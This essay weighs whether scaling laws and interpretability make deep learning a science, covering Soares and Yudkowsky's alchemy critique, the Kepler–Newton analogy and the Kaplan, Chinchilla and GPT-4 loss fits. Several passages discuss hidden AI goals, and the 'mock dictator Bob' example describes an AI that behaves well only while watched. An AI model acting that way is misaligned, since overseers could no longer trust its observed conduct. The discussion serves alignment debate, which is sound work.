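# Scaling laws and interpretability as evidence that deep learning is becoming a science

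## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

Deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence behind today's language models, involves training large neural networks on data instead of writing rules by hand. Over the past decade, researchers have found formulas, known as scaling laws, that predict a network's performance from its size and the amount of data and computation used to train it. Other researchers have identified parts of trained networks that carry out particular computations, or have tracked how such parts form during training. Some people take these findings as evidence that deep learning is becoming a science. Critics, especially those who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, answer that the field still resembles alchemy because its practitioners get results they can't explain. They add that the findings don't allow anyone to predict what a trained system will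 try to achieve.

### How training works

A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Before training, the parameters are random, so the predictions are useless.

To improve them, engineers need a measure of how bad they are. This is the loss. For a language model it is the average surprise at the next piece of text:

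L(θ) = −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | the tokens before it; θ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters and N for the number of tokens. With natural logarithms, a correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 1/100.

Calculus then supplies, for every parameter, the slope of the loss: how much the loss would change if that one number rose slightly and the others stayed put. The training program moves each parameter a small step downhill,

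θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

where ∇L is the list of slopes and η is a step size that the engineers choose. Then it takes the next batch of text and does the same again. This is gradient descent. Course notes from Boston University, *NN I*, use the picture of a walker lost in mountain fog, who feels which way the ground falls most steeply, takes a few steps, and feels again. The walker can follow that rule perfectly without any idea of which valley it leads to.

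Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose parameters Meta has published, shows the scale involved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the critics, describe it in *A Full Description of an LLM*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The model has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and turns each one into a list of 16,384 numbers, which alone takes about 2.1 billion parameters. The lists then pass through 126 layers. In each layer, an "attention" step updates each token's list using those of earlier tokens (so that "right" can be read as a direction or as "correct"), and another step transforms each list separately. Meta trained the model's 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took around 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of about 11.8, and everything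 the finished model can do came from training that reduced this loss.

Meta's engineers chose the size of the vocabulary, the number of layers and the rule for adjusting the parameters, but nobody chose the 405 billion values or decided what the 16,384 numbers for "right" should mean. Some of the human choices also rest on trial and error. Each layer uses a formula called SwiGLU because it did well when researchers tested several variants. Their paper jokingly credits its success to "divine benevolence" and offers no other explanation.

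### Why the makers do not know what they made

IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, also contained many numbers. But Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* that its engineers could have explained every one of them and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. People had put each number there for a reason, whereas gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to a slope, which indicates that a small change would have lowered the loss on one batch of text. The slope doesn't show what the parameter contributes in combination with billions of others.

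Anyone can download Llama's parameters and repeat its arithmetic. But a full record of a network's arithmetic, though it accounts for each output, is at the wrong level of description to answer most of the questions people have about the network. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of a car's differential, the gearing that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. Quantum physics covers every atom in the differential but is no help to someone who wants to know how the gears mesh.

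Researchers with no stake in predictions of doom describe the situation in much the same way. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine, for *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), that you can water and weed a tomato plant without knowing how it works. The computer scientist David Bau explained the training procedure to Persuasion in a couple of sentences and said the mystery is what happens inside the model. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took the contrary view, telling the US president that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. It later repeated the claim to the UK Parliament. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and one of the firm's partners later conceded that it was.

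### The charge of alchemy

Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, made the case in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023). The essay begins, "AI used to be a science." Early researchers wanted a working theory of cognition but failed to find one. Soares says their successors mostly gave up that ambition and build enormous networks instead. He cites the "bitter lesson", the observation that methods which exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human insight, and infers that the fastest way to build stronger systems will continue to reveal little about how they work. He exempts interpretability research, which he says lays part of the foundation for a possible future science.

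The essay is more specific than most versions of the complaint, because Soares describes what full understanding would look like. Researchers could write small programs by hand that do parts of what trained networks do and that nobody previously knew how to write. They could identify in advance the strange failures and exploits that they now discover by accident. Several teams with those abilities would have competing models of how AI minds will work at larger scale, and could test them against each other. He thinks researchers now mostly lack precise knowledge of what passes for "motivations" inside a language model and of how the stages of training affect them. He also predicts that anyone who did see how these models compute their outputs would find a mess of hacks and coincidences.

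Soares wants a science because of the three obstacles in his title. First, research that helps people aim an AI will probably also make it more capable, and the capability gains will come sooner. Second, without a mature science, officials cannot tell a real safety plan from one that only sounds plausible. Third, at some point a theory of the AI's cognition has to be right the first time it is used with high stakes. To illustrate this, he imagines testing Bob, a candidate for dictator, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

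The word "alchemy" comes from the 2025 book, which has a chapter called *An Alchemy, Not a Science*, and does not appear in the essay. In the supplement page *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine alchemists in the year 1100 with six plans for turning lead into gold. None of the plans would work, because nobody in the field knew enough to make a workable one, though a bystander might expect one of the six to succeed. They think current plans for controlling superhuman AI have the same problem. In a mature field, they write, experts would discuss the forces that govern an AI's internals and how these shift as it becomes more intelligent or its surroundings change. The experts would test rival theories of those shifts against data, and would know which parts of the system to monitor and what each signal meant. People in an immature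 field take measurements because that is easier than working out which readings should cause alarm. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the Titan submersible, whose operators had strain gauges on the hull.

Yudkowsky and Soares admire interpretability research but estimate that it is between 1/50th and 1/5,000th of the way to where it needs to be. One case they discuss is that language models used to answer that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent lab, looked at which activations, the model's internal numbers, were strongest when a small Llama model made this mistake. Several of them usually responded to dates, the September 11 attacks or Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 as a date or verse. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but noted that the same repair would have been trivial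 in a five-line program. The fractions are guesses with no method behind them, so they reflect how Yudkowsky and Soares feel about the gap and are little evidence of its size.

The same accusation had already caused a quarrel within machine learning. Ali Rahimi of Google told the NIPS conference in December 2017 that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun of Facebook called this insulting and wrong in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, arguing that the telescope came before the theory of optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi said he wanted simple experiments and simple theorems, not mathematics for its own sake.

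### The replies to Soares

Several readers answered Soares's essay in its comment section. One wrote that an entire science of deep learning already exists, much of it about high-level behaviour and relevant to safety, and that Soares seemed either not to know it or to dismiss it. Another compared his opening line to saying that aerodynamics used to be a science until people started building planes, and argued that any definition of science loose enough to include chemistry would have to include AI research too. A third noted that the Wright brothers found much of the received wisdom about flight to be wrong and made their own measurements from gliders. On that reading, people come to understand flight through patient empirical work on a device that flies a little.

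A participant who had talked with Soares then posted a paraphrase of his answer. Soares thought the progress in interpretability was real and was not claiming that people understand nothing about deep networks. He was comparing that understanding with how well engineers can predict or explain an ordinary human-designed system. By that standard, he said, nobody had predicted the specific capabilities or exploits of new systems, and nobody had learned from a trained network how to build a better cognitive algorithm by hand. He likened present knowledge to that of someone who studies a computer's binary code and may correctly work out how the memory is organised, but still does not understand the program.

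With this clarification, Soares's claim is that the existing knowledge is of the wrong kind or falls far short, so a critic has to show more than that some knowledge exists. A single well-explained network, which would refute a claim of total ignorance, is not enough.

### The argument in three premises

Set out in steps, the case for optimism runs:

1. Deep learning shows stable, quantitative regularities and identifiable mechanisms.
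2. These mark a field that is leaving its prescientific phase.
3. The resulting science covers, or will cover, what people need in order to know a model's goals.

The regularities in premise (1) are mainly scaling laws. The mechanisms come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to find the parts and steps inside a trained network that produce its behaviour, and from developmental interpretability, which studies how this structure forms during training. Those who raise the objection accept much of this.

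The objection disputes premise (2). A phenomenological law describes how measured quantities vary together without deriving the relation from causes. An explanatory theory lets one derive such laws, their constants and the limits within which they hold. Critics see plenty of phenomenological laws in deep learning but hardly any explanatory theory, and they compare the field to astronomy when it had Kepler's laws but not Newton's theory. LeCun's examples help the optimists less than they may seem to here, because he conceded that theory lagged behind practice and argued only that this is normal. Simon and co-authors gave a bolder answer in 2026, arguing that the missing theory, which they call "learning mechanics", has begun to emerge.

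The meaning of "prescientific" is disputed, but the usual reference is Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" for an achievement so convincing that a research community takes it as the model for further work, including which questions to ask and what an answer should look like. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools each start again from the foundations. They accumulate observations, many of them borrowed from practical crafts, but have no common theory for deciding which ones matter. Kuhn's example was the study of light before Newton. Once a field has a paradigm, researchers stop arguing about foundations and work on the puzzles that arise from it. Deep learning is hard to place in this scheme because its practitioners share methods to an unusual degree but have no shared account of why those methods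 work as well as they do. Nearly all of them train by gradient descent and judge the result by its loss. Kuhn's criterion also concerns agreement among researchers, who could meet it and still have nothing to say about goals.

The objection denies only premise (3) outright. A goal here means what a model steers towards across situations, including those unlike its training data, which researchers call off-distribution. The loss is an average over text of the kind the model trained on, so two networks could reach the same loss and behave quite differently in situations that the text never covered. A formula that outputs only the loss would give the same result for both. Hopes for premise (3) therefore rest more on interpretability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the conventional wisdom for decades was that models were inscrutable, and that this has changed. Course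 material from the Bau Lab lists a lie detector for AI among the things the field may eventually provide.

Two commenters on Soares's essay raised points that bear on this premise. One questioned whether knowing how a network will generalise requires knowing its algorithms in detail, and thought it hasty to rule out a theory of the high-level properties alone. Nobody in the exchange produced such a theory, so the point leaves premise (3) possible but does not support it. The other asked how anyone who thinks a model's motivations are unknown can also be confident that the model does not care about what its trainers wanted. Someone replied that this uncertainty is the problem, because the outputs of a black box cannot establish what its motivations are. That seems right, and it justifies caution. But Soares makes a more definite prediction, that such systems will by default care about nothing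 good by human standards, and ignorance of their goals cannot establish that.

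## Kepler's laws, Newton's theory and what the comparison implies

Johannes Kepler published three laws of planetary motion between 1609 and 1619, working mainly from the naked-eye records of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe:

1. Each planet moves round the Sun in an ellipse, with the Sun at one focus.
2. The line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.
3. The square of a planet's period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun.

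It follows from the equal areas that a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun. Mars, whose distance varies between 1.38 and 1.67 times the Earth's average, moves about a fifth faster at its nearest point than at its farthest. The third law connects one planet with another. If T is the period in Earth years and a is the average distance in units of the Earth's, then

T² = a³

For Mars, a is 1.524. The cube of that is 3.54, and the square root of 3.54 is 1.88, so Mars should take 1.88 years to go round the Sun, as it does. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the planets fall on a straight line with a slope of 3/2. Scaling laws in deep learning are also power laws, with the loss in place of the period. Kepler's laws don't explain why the slope is 3/2, or why the same constant applies to every planet.

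### What Newton added

Newton's account, published in 1687, rests mainly on the inverse-square law of gravitation and the law of motion F = ma, which gives a body's acceleration under a force. The physicist Emanuel Derman stresses in *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature* that neither law is enough alone, because a force law doesn't specify how a planet will move in response. He also points out that Newton could not have found the force law by regression, since he had no measurements of the force between masses at various distances. Newton proposed both laws and showed that Kepler's follow from them.

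The proof for an ellipse is long, but a circular orbit takes a few lines. Suppose a planet of mass m circles the Sun, of mass M, at distance r and speed v. Staying on the circle requires an acceleration of v²/r towards the centre, and gravity has to supply it:

GMm/r² = mv²/r

The speed is the circumference divided by the period, v = 2πr/T. Substituting this and rearranging gives

T² = (4π²/GM) r³

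This is Kepler's third law, and its exponent follows from the inverse-square law of gravity. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, the same steps would give T² proportional to r⁴, and Mars would take 2.32 years to orbit the Sun. The theory also explains why heavy and light planets share the same constant. It contains the Sun's mass, but the planet's mass cancels.

This is somewhat circular, because astronomers usually calculate GM from the orbits. But the same M has to work for every planet, and physicists can measure G separately with lead balls in a laboratory. Newton's theory still needs measured constants, but it replaces many of them with a few.

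Jupiter's moons show what Newton's theory adds to Kepler's law. Io circles Jupiter at 0.002819 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, in 0.004843 years, so its T²/a³ is about 1,047, compared with 1 for the planets. Someone with only Kepler's law could record this as another constant, but with Newton's formula they could use it to calculate that Jupiter has 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass.

The theory also covers falling objects on Earth. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree, so it should accelerate towards the Earth 3,600 times less, at 0.0027 metres per second squared. The Moon's distance and period give the same figure. Some comets pass the Sun on an open curve and never return. Kepler's third law doesn't apply to them because they have no period, but Newton's equations still give their paths.

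Finally, Newton's theory shows where Kepler's laws go wrong. A planet pulls on the Sun as well, so the exact constant in Kepler's third law has M + m in place of M. This shortens Jupiter's twelve-year period by about two days. The planets also pull on each other. When Jupiter passes between Saturn and the Sun, its pull on Saturn is about 1/220 of the Sun's, so Saturn's orbit can't be a perfect ellipse.

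### Four tests

The history suggests four questions to ask of any regularity in deep learning:

1. Does the law predict new cases? Kepler's did. When William Herschel found Uranus in 1781, at 19.2 times the Earth's distance, the third law gave a period of 84 years, which is correct.
2. Can anyone derive its constants? Kepler read his from the data, and Newton derived the power and tied the constant to the Sun's mass.
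3. Can people tell in advance where it will fail? With Kepler's laws alone they could not.
4. Does it reach quantities that nobody used in fitting it? From Newton's theory astronomers got the mass of Jupiter and the acceleration of the Moon, though Kepler had fitted only positions and times.

These are matters of degree. Nothing in Newton's theory indicated that it would fail for Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 arcseconds a century more than the theory predicts. Einstein explained the excess in 1915.

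### Cartwright's defence of the humbler laws

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues in *Do the Laws of Physics State the Facts?* that deeper laws are often less true. Her example is Newton's law of gravitation, which, read literally, gives the total force between any two bodies. But many bodies also carry electric charge, which changes the total force. Between the electron and the proton in an atom, the electric attraction is about 10³⁹ times stronger than the gravitational one.

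Cartwright accepts that adding the condition "if no other forces are at work" makes the law true, but the law then no longer helps explain cases where several forces act, which most need explaining. She concludes that truth and explanatory power trade off. The generalisations of biologists and engineers, qualified by "usually" or "for the most part", describe actual behaviour more accurately than the fundamental laws of physics do.

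The obvious reply is that gravity and electricity each contribute a force, that each law correctly describes its own contribution, and that the forces add. Cartwright answers that only the total force occurs in nature, and that the addition is something people do with numbers. She also says that mechanics is unusual in having a general rule for combining causes. Engineers working with diffusion, heat or electric current mostly use old phenomenological laws (Fick's, Fourier's and Ohm's), because the equations of statistical mechanics are too complicated. A colleague of hers estimated that 90 per cent of engineering systems are beyond the methods of statistical mechanics.

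The engineers' laws also have exceptions. Fick's law relates the speed of diffusion to differences in concentration, but it becomes inaccurate if the temperature varies too, because temperature differences also drive a flow. Engineers can add a term for this, but it works only for the combination of concentration and temperature differences.

Defenders of fundamental laws think Cartwright asks too much. *Reduction to the Fundamental*, a set of lecture notes from the London School of Economics, gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from another. Its motion looks lawless although its equations are simple, so messy behaviour is poor evidence against simple laws. The notes add that testing only a law's consequences or approximations can give people good reason to believe it. They also cite Carl Hoefer's example of hydrogen, where a single equation gives, with great accuracy,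 the colours of light the gas emits.

The planets are a poor example for Cartwright's argument, since Newton's theory is more accurate there than Kepler's laws. They are also unusually easy for physics. The Sun has more than 99.8 per cent of the Solar System's mass, so a law that ignores the gravity of everything else is nearly right. Nobody has shown that one cause dominates the training of a neural network in this way. If training is more like diffusion in an unevenly heated liquid, researchers may end up with many reliable local laws, each with its own corrections, and no single theory that yields them all.

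### Precedent or objection

Jonathan Rosenfeld used the comparison early on, in his MIT doctoral thesis *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), to describe a research programme. He likened his formulas to Kepler's laws and said he wanted to "graduate" to Newton's. One formula gives the error of image-recognition networks after pruning, the removal of some of their connections. It has five adjustable constants and covers 4,301 networks, with a typical deviation of just under 6 per cent. Much of that deviation may be noise, because retraining the same networks from different random starting points changes the error by about 3.4 per cent. Each constant has a clear meaning, such as the height of a plateau or the steepness of a slope, but Rosenfeld got their values by fitting, which puts him in almost exactly Kepler's position.

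Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, find the precedent encouraging. They list Kepler's laws with those of Snell, Boyle, Hooke, Ohm and others as regularities that scientists measured before they could explain them. Because this has happened so often, they think deep learning is developing in a familiar way.

The difficulty is that a list of laws that found their theory leaves out the ones that never did. Planetary astronomy has a good example in the Titius–Bode rule, an eighteenth-century formula for the planets' distances:

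a = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

With n = 0, 1 and 2, the rule gives roughly the distances of Venus, the Earth and Mars. It gave 19.6 for the next planet beyond Saturn, and astronomers found Uranus at 19.2. It gave 2.8 for a gap between Mars and Jupiter, and they found the asteroid Ceres at 2.77. But it gave 38.8 for Neptune, which is at 30.1. No accepted theory yields the rule, and many astronomers regard it as a coincidence. A formula can therefore predict two new cases without leading to a theory, which is why the other three tests matter.

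The Kepler story may also make progress look too dependent on one genius. The online essay *We have in fact reverse engineered alien datastructures* uses quantum physics as its example instead. Between 1900 and 1925, physicists worked with a patchwork of rules about allowed orbits in atoms. They knew the rules were inconsistent with each other, but the rules agreed with many experiments, and Heisenberg built his theory partly by rearranging the numbers in them. The essay's author thinks interpretability is in some ways already past that stage. A commenter replied that physics may be easier because its parts combine predictably, whereas understanding single neurons in a brain has not led to understanding large groups of them.

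Ziming Liu, who works on the physics of AI himself, is less hopeful about the present in *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts* (2025). He places most of the field at Tycho Brahe's stage of observation and calls talk of its "Newtonian mechanics" premature. He considers even the observations primitive, because most people track only a handful of performance scores. He blames this partly on scaling laws, which let developers improve their systems without understanding them, and partly on journals and conferences, which seldom accept a curious finding without a story attached. He shares the aim of the field but thinks researchers should collect more phenomena first.

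The comparison also supports an objection about goals. Kepler's third law gives the same period for a planet and a boulder at the same distance from the Sun, so no one could use it to work out what Mars is made of. Similarly, a scaling law could give the same loss for two models with different goals.

Newton's derivation strengthens this objection. The planet's mass cancels out to a very good approximation, which explains why a planet's period carries almost no information about its mass. A successful theory of the loss might likewise explain why the loss carries no information about goals. On this argument, a theory of deep learning comparable to Newton's would not be enough by itself, because it would also matter which quantities its equations contained.

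Once astronomers could calculate what an orbit should be, small departures from it became informative. Astronomers used these departures to estimate the masses of planets without moons and, in 1846, to find Neptune from irregularities in the motion of Uranus. A theory that predicted a model's loss precisely enough might make departures from its predictions informative too. But nobody has such a theory, since Simon and colleagues concede that no framework reliably predicts the exponents of scaling laws in realistic settings. Even with one, someone would still have to show that a model's goals have a detectable effect on its loss.

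### When the equations come first

The comparison is limited because Newton had to discover the force that moves the planets, whereas engineers wrote the rule that updates a neural network's parameters. They can also record every parameter, activation and slope during training. Simon and colleagues say that training therefore exposes its own "equations of motion", and that a theory is hard to develop because training is complex, not because it is hidden.

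*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that borrows its methods from physics, draws the parallel with gases and steam engines. Engineers and physicists worked out thermodynamics, the large-scale laws of heat and pressure, from observation. Statistical mechanics later derived those laws from the motion of molecules. Boyle's law, that halving a gas's volume at constant temperature doubles its pressure, is a simple case. Take N molecules of mass m bouncing about in a volume V. Adding up their impacts on the walls gives the pressure P:

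PV = ⅓ N m ⟨v²⟩

Here ⟨v²⟩ is the average squared speed, which depends on the temperature. At a fixed temperature the right-hand side is constant, which is Boyle's law. The derivation gives the value of the constant without tracking individual molecules. It treats molecules as points that don't attract each other, so we should expect the law to fail in a very dense gas, and it does.

If deep learning is like this, its researchers already have the equations, which Newton lacked, and need a way of averaging. But knowing the equations may not be enough. Chemists still needed experiments after Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that physicists completely knew the laws underlying the whole of chemistry, and that the only difficulty was equations "much too complicated to be soluble".

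A gas is also easier to describe with averages than a trained network is, because its molecules are interchangeable and their exact arrangement hardly matters. Randomly shuffling a trained network's parameters would make it produce nonsense, even though every average over the parameters would stay the same. The loss is a promising subject for a statistical theory because it is itself an average over a large amount of text. A model's behavior in a rare situation is less promising, because it may depend on details that averaging discards.

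Yudkowsky and Soares give a more general answer in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that a person can understand physics, biochemistry and the firing of neurons and still find a friend's decision baffling. They think someone who understands everything about weights, activations and gradient descent can likewise be baffled when an AI does something unexpected, because that knowledge is at the wrong level of abstraction.

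Their example of the car's differential shows what the right level would provide. The gears keep the average speed of the two wheels equal to the speed of the housing that the engine turns:

(left wheel speed + right wheel speed)/2 = housing speed

On a bend, therefore, the outer wheel speeds up by exactly as much as the inner wheel slows down. The equation has only three quantities and holds for steel or plastic gears, regardless of how their atoms behave.

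This shows that knowing the training equations is not enough, but researchers might still get from those equations to a better level of explanation, as physicists did with gases. The differential is also a convenient example, because engineers designed it out of gears, so it was bound to have a level at which gears explain it. Nobody designed the inside of a language model, so researchers have to look inside to find out whether it has such a level. Soares expects a mess, while much interpretability research assumes that the model has parts with identifiable functions.

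Simon and colleagues are closer to the critics on where goals belong than their paper's title suggests. They divide the study of deep learning into physics, biology and psychology, and put a model's capabilities, personality and goals under psychology. Their own theory falls under physics, which they describe as the farthest from psychology and too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. They expect interpretability, which they class as biology, to connect physics and psychology.

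## Scaling laws and what they predict

Developers can usually afford to train their largest model only once, so they have to choose its size and the amount of training text before they know how well it will perform. To guide that choice, they train many small models, fit a formula called a scaling law to the losses, and use it to estimate the loss of a much larger model. Theorists disagree about why the loss should follow a power law, but developers can fit the formula without knowing why.

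### The first fits

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how a network's error falls as its training set grows. They worked at the Chinese company Baidu and covered translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. For each task they took random samples of a large dataset, starting with about 0.1 per cent of it and roughly doubling the sample each time, and searched for the best model at every size. This took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 50 years. The errors followed

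ε(m) = αm^β

where ε is the error on data kept out of training, m is the number of training examples, α is a constant for the task and model, and β is the exponent, a negative number. On logarithmic axes this is a straight line with slope β.

Earlier theoretical work mostly predicted an exponent β of −0.5 or −1, but the measured values lay between −0.07 and −0.35. In translation β was −0.128, so doubling the data cut the error by 8.5 per cent, whereas an exponent of −0.5 would have cut it by 29 per cent. Better network designs lowered the error at every dataset size but did not change β. The power law holds only over a middle range of dataset sizes, because a network with very little data does no better than guessing, and with enough data its error should level off.

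Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, concentrated on language models and varied more things. Their models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They also changed the networks' shape, the length of the passages and the number of passages in each training step. When only one resource is in short supply, they found, the loss L follows one of these formulas:

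L(N) = (N₀/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D₀/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

N is now the number of parameters, excluding those that turn tokens into lists of numbers. D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the amount of computation, or compute, assuming that engineers divide it optimally between a larger model and more training. The fitted constants are N₀ = 8.8 × 10¹³ parameters, D₀ = 5.4 × 10¹³ tokens and C₀ = 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The constants' values depend on how engineers split text into tokens, and Kaplan and colleagues attach no fundamental meaning to them.

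The exponents determine how much the loss falls as resources grow. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.050, or 0.89, a fall of 11 per cent. Ten times the parameters, with plenty of data, cuts it by 16 per cent. Halving the loss through compute alone would take 2²⁰ times as much, or about a million times. The gains are small but very regular, and the compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude.

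The shape of the network hardly affected its loss. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. Kaplan and colleagues compared this to the ideal gas law, which holds regardless of most details of a gas's molecules.

### The Chinchilla formula

The 2020 formulas have no floor. With enough compute the loss would approach zero, which is impossible because nobody can predict every next word of a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula with a floor:

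L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having only N parameters (here counting all of them), and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of the penalties, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

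For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28
= 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163
= 1.94

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/7 would have about the same loss.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model of exactly this size, called Chinchilla. It used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. For Gopher, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99. Compared with Chinchilla, Gopher's extra parameters lower the predicted loss by 0.03, but its shortage of text raises it by 0.09. Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, including MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, on which it scored 67.5 per cent, over 7 points more than Gopher.

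The best division of a budget follows from the formula. Training takes about 6ND operations. Each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition for every token, and working out the slopes takes about twice as much again. If C = 6ND is fixed, calculus puts the lowest loss where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, moving a little compute from model size to data helps as much as it hurts. Solving for N shows that the best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)). Because α and β are similar, the exponent is close to a half. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore make the model about three times as large and train it on about three times as much text.

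### The forecast for GPT-4

The best-known test of a scaling law is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training of GPT-4 began, and without using any partial results from it, the company's engineers forecast its final loss. They fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models that they had trained in the same way, none with more than 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Here c is the floor and b is a negative exponent. They measured the loss on the company's own computer code, which was not in the training data. GPT-4's final loss fell almost on the curve.

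The first of the four tests is whether a law predicts new cases, and this one did, extrapolating much further than Kepler's law did for Uranus. But such forecasts are easier than they sound, because loss changes slowly with compute. With an exponent of −0.050 and no floor, 10,000 times the compute lowers the loss by 37 per cent. Wrongly using −0.045 would predict a fall of 34 per cent, making the forecast loss only 5 per cent too high. OpenAI also withheld the model's size and training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the fit.

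The engineers made a second forecast, about an ability. HumanEval is a set of small programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems, they found that

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^−k

with new constants α and k. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and recorded their forecasts before training finished, using models with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. OpenAI reports that the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It also concedes that some abilities remain hard to predict. On one test, called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had become worse as they grew, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

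### Two laws that disagreed

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most additional compute to make models larger. In their fit, the best model size N grows with compute C as C^0.73, so with ten times the compute, a model should be about five times larger but trained on only about twice as much text. Developers followed this advice when they chose the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The 2022 results put the exponent near 0.50, which implies that those models were too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

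Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the discrepancy with the 2020 results to the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. Engineers normally raise it from zero during a short warm-up and then lower it over the rest of the run, but the 2020 team had lowered it on the same timetable for short and long runs. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 training runs. They first copied the 2020 experiments, whose exponent had been 0.88 before the 2020 team adjusted it to 0.73, and then corrected one thing at a time.

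| Set-up | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 experiments | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate in step with each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune the learning rate and related settings for each size, without lowering the rate | 0.50 |

The last layer turns the network's final numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. It accounts for most of the computation in the smallest models, so leaving it out greatly understated the computation they needed. The warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the entire ideal run for some small models, so those models needed extra text to get past it. The explanation from 2022 accounts for only 0.03 of the gap, and the final row reaches 0.50 without learning-rate decay.

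In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) instead started from the Chinchilla formula and simulated what researchers would have measured if they had used only small models and left out the parameters that handle the vocabulary. The simulated exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. When those parameters are left out, the relation between compute and the best model size is not a power law, but it looks like one over the range of the 2020 experiments. Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to this way of counting parameters than Porian and colleagues do. On either account, the exponent of 0.73 came partly from how researchers ran and measured the 2020 experiments.

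A power law can fit the data closely and still lead to bad advice. In the reproduction of the 2020 experiments, the power law accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation in the best model size, slightly more than it did after all the corrections. Yet the advice based on those experiments led companies to misspend large sums.

The Chinchilla constants had errors too. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they extracted 240 of the models from a graph in the 2022 paper, working out each loss from the colour of a dot. Their fit was

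L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

Besiroglu and colleagues found two faults in the original paper. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made the program that searched for the best constants stop too early. The paper had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to make the data penalty about 13 per cent too large for a typical dataset. The early stop explains why the original margins of error were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

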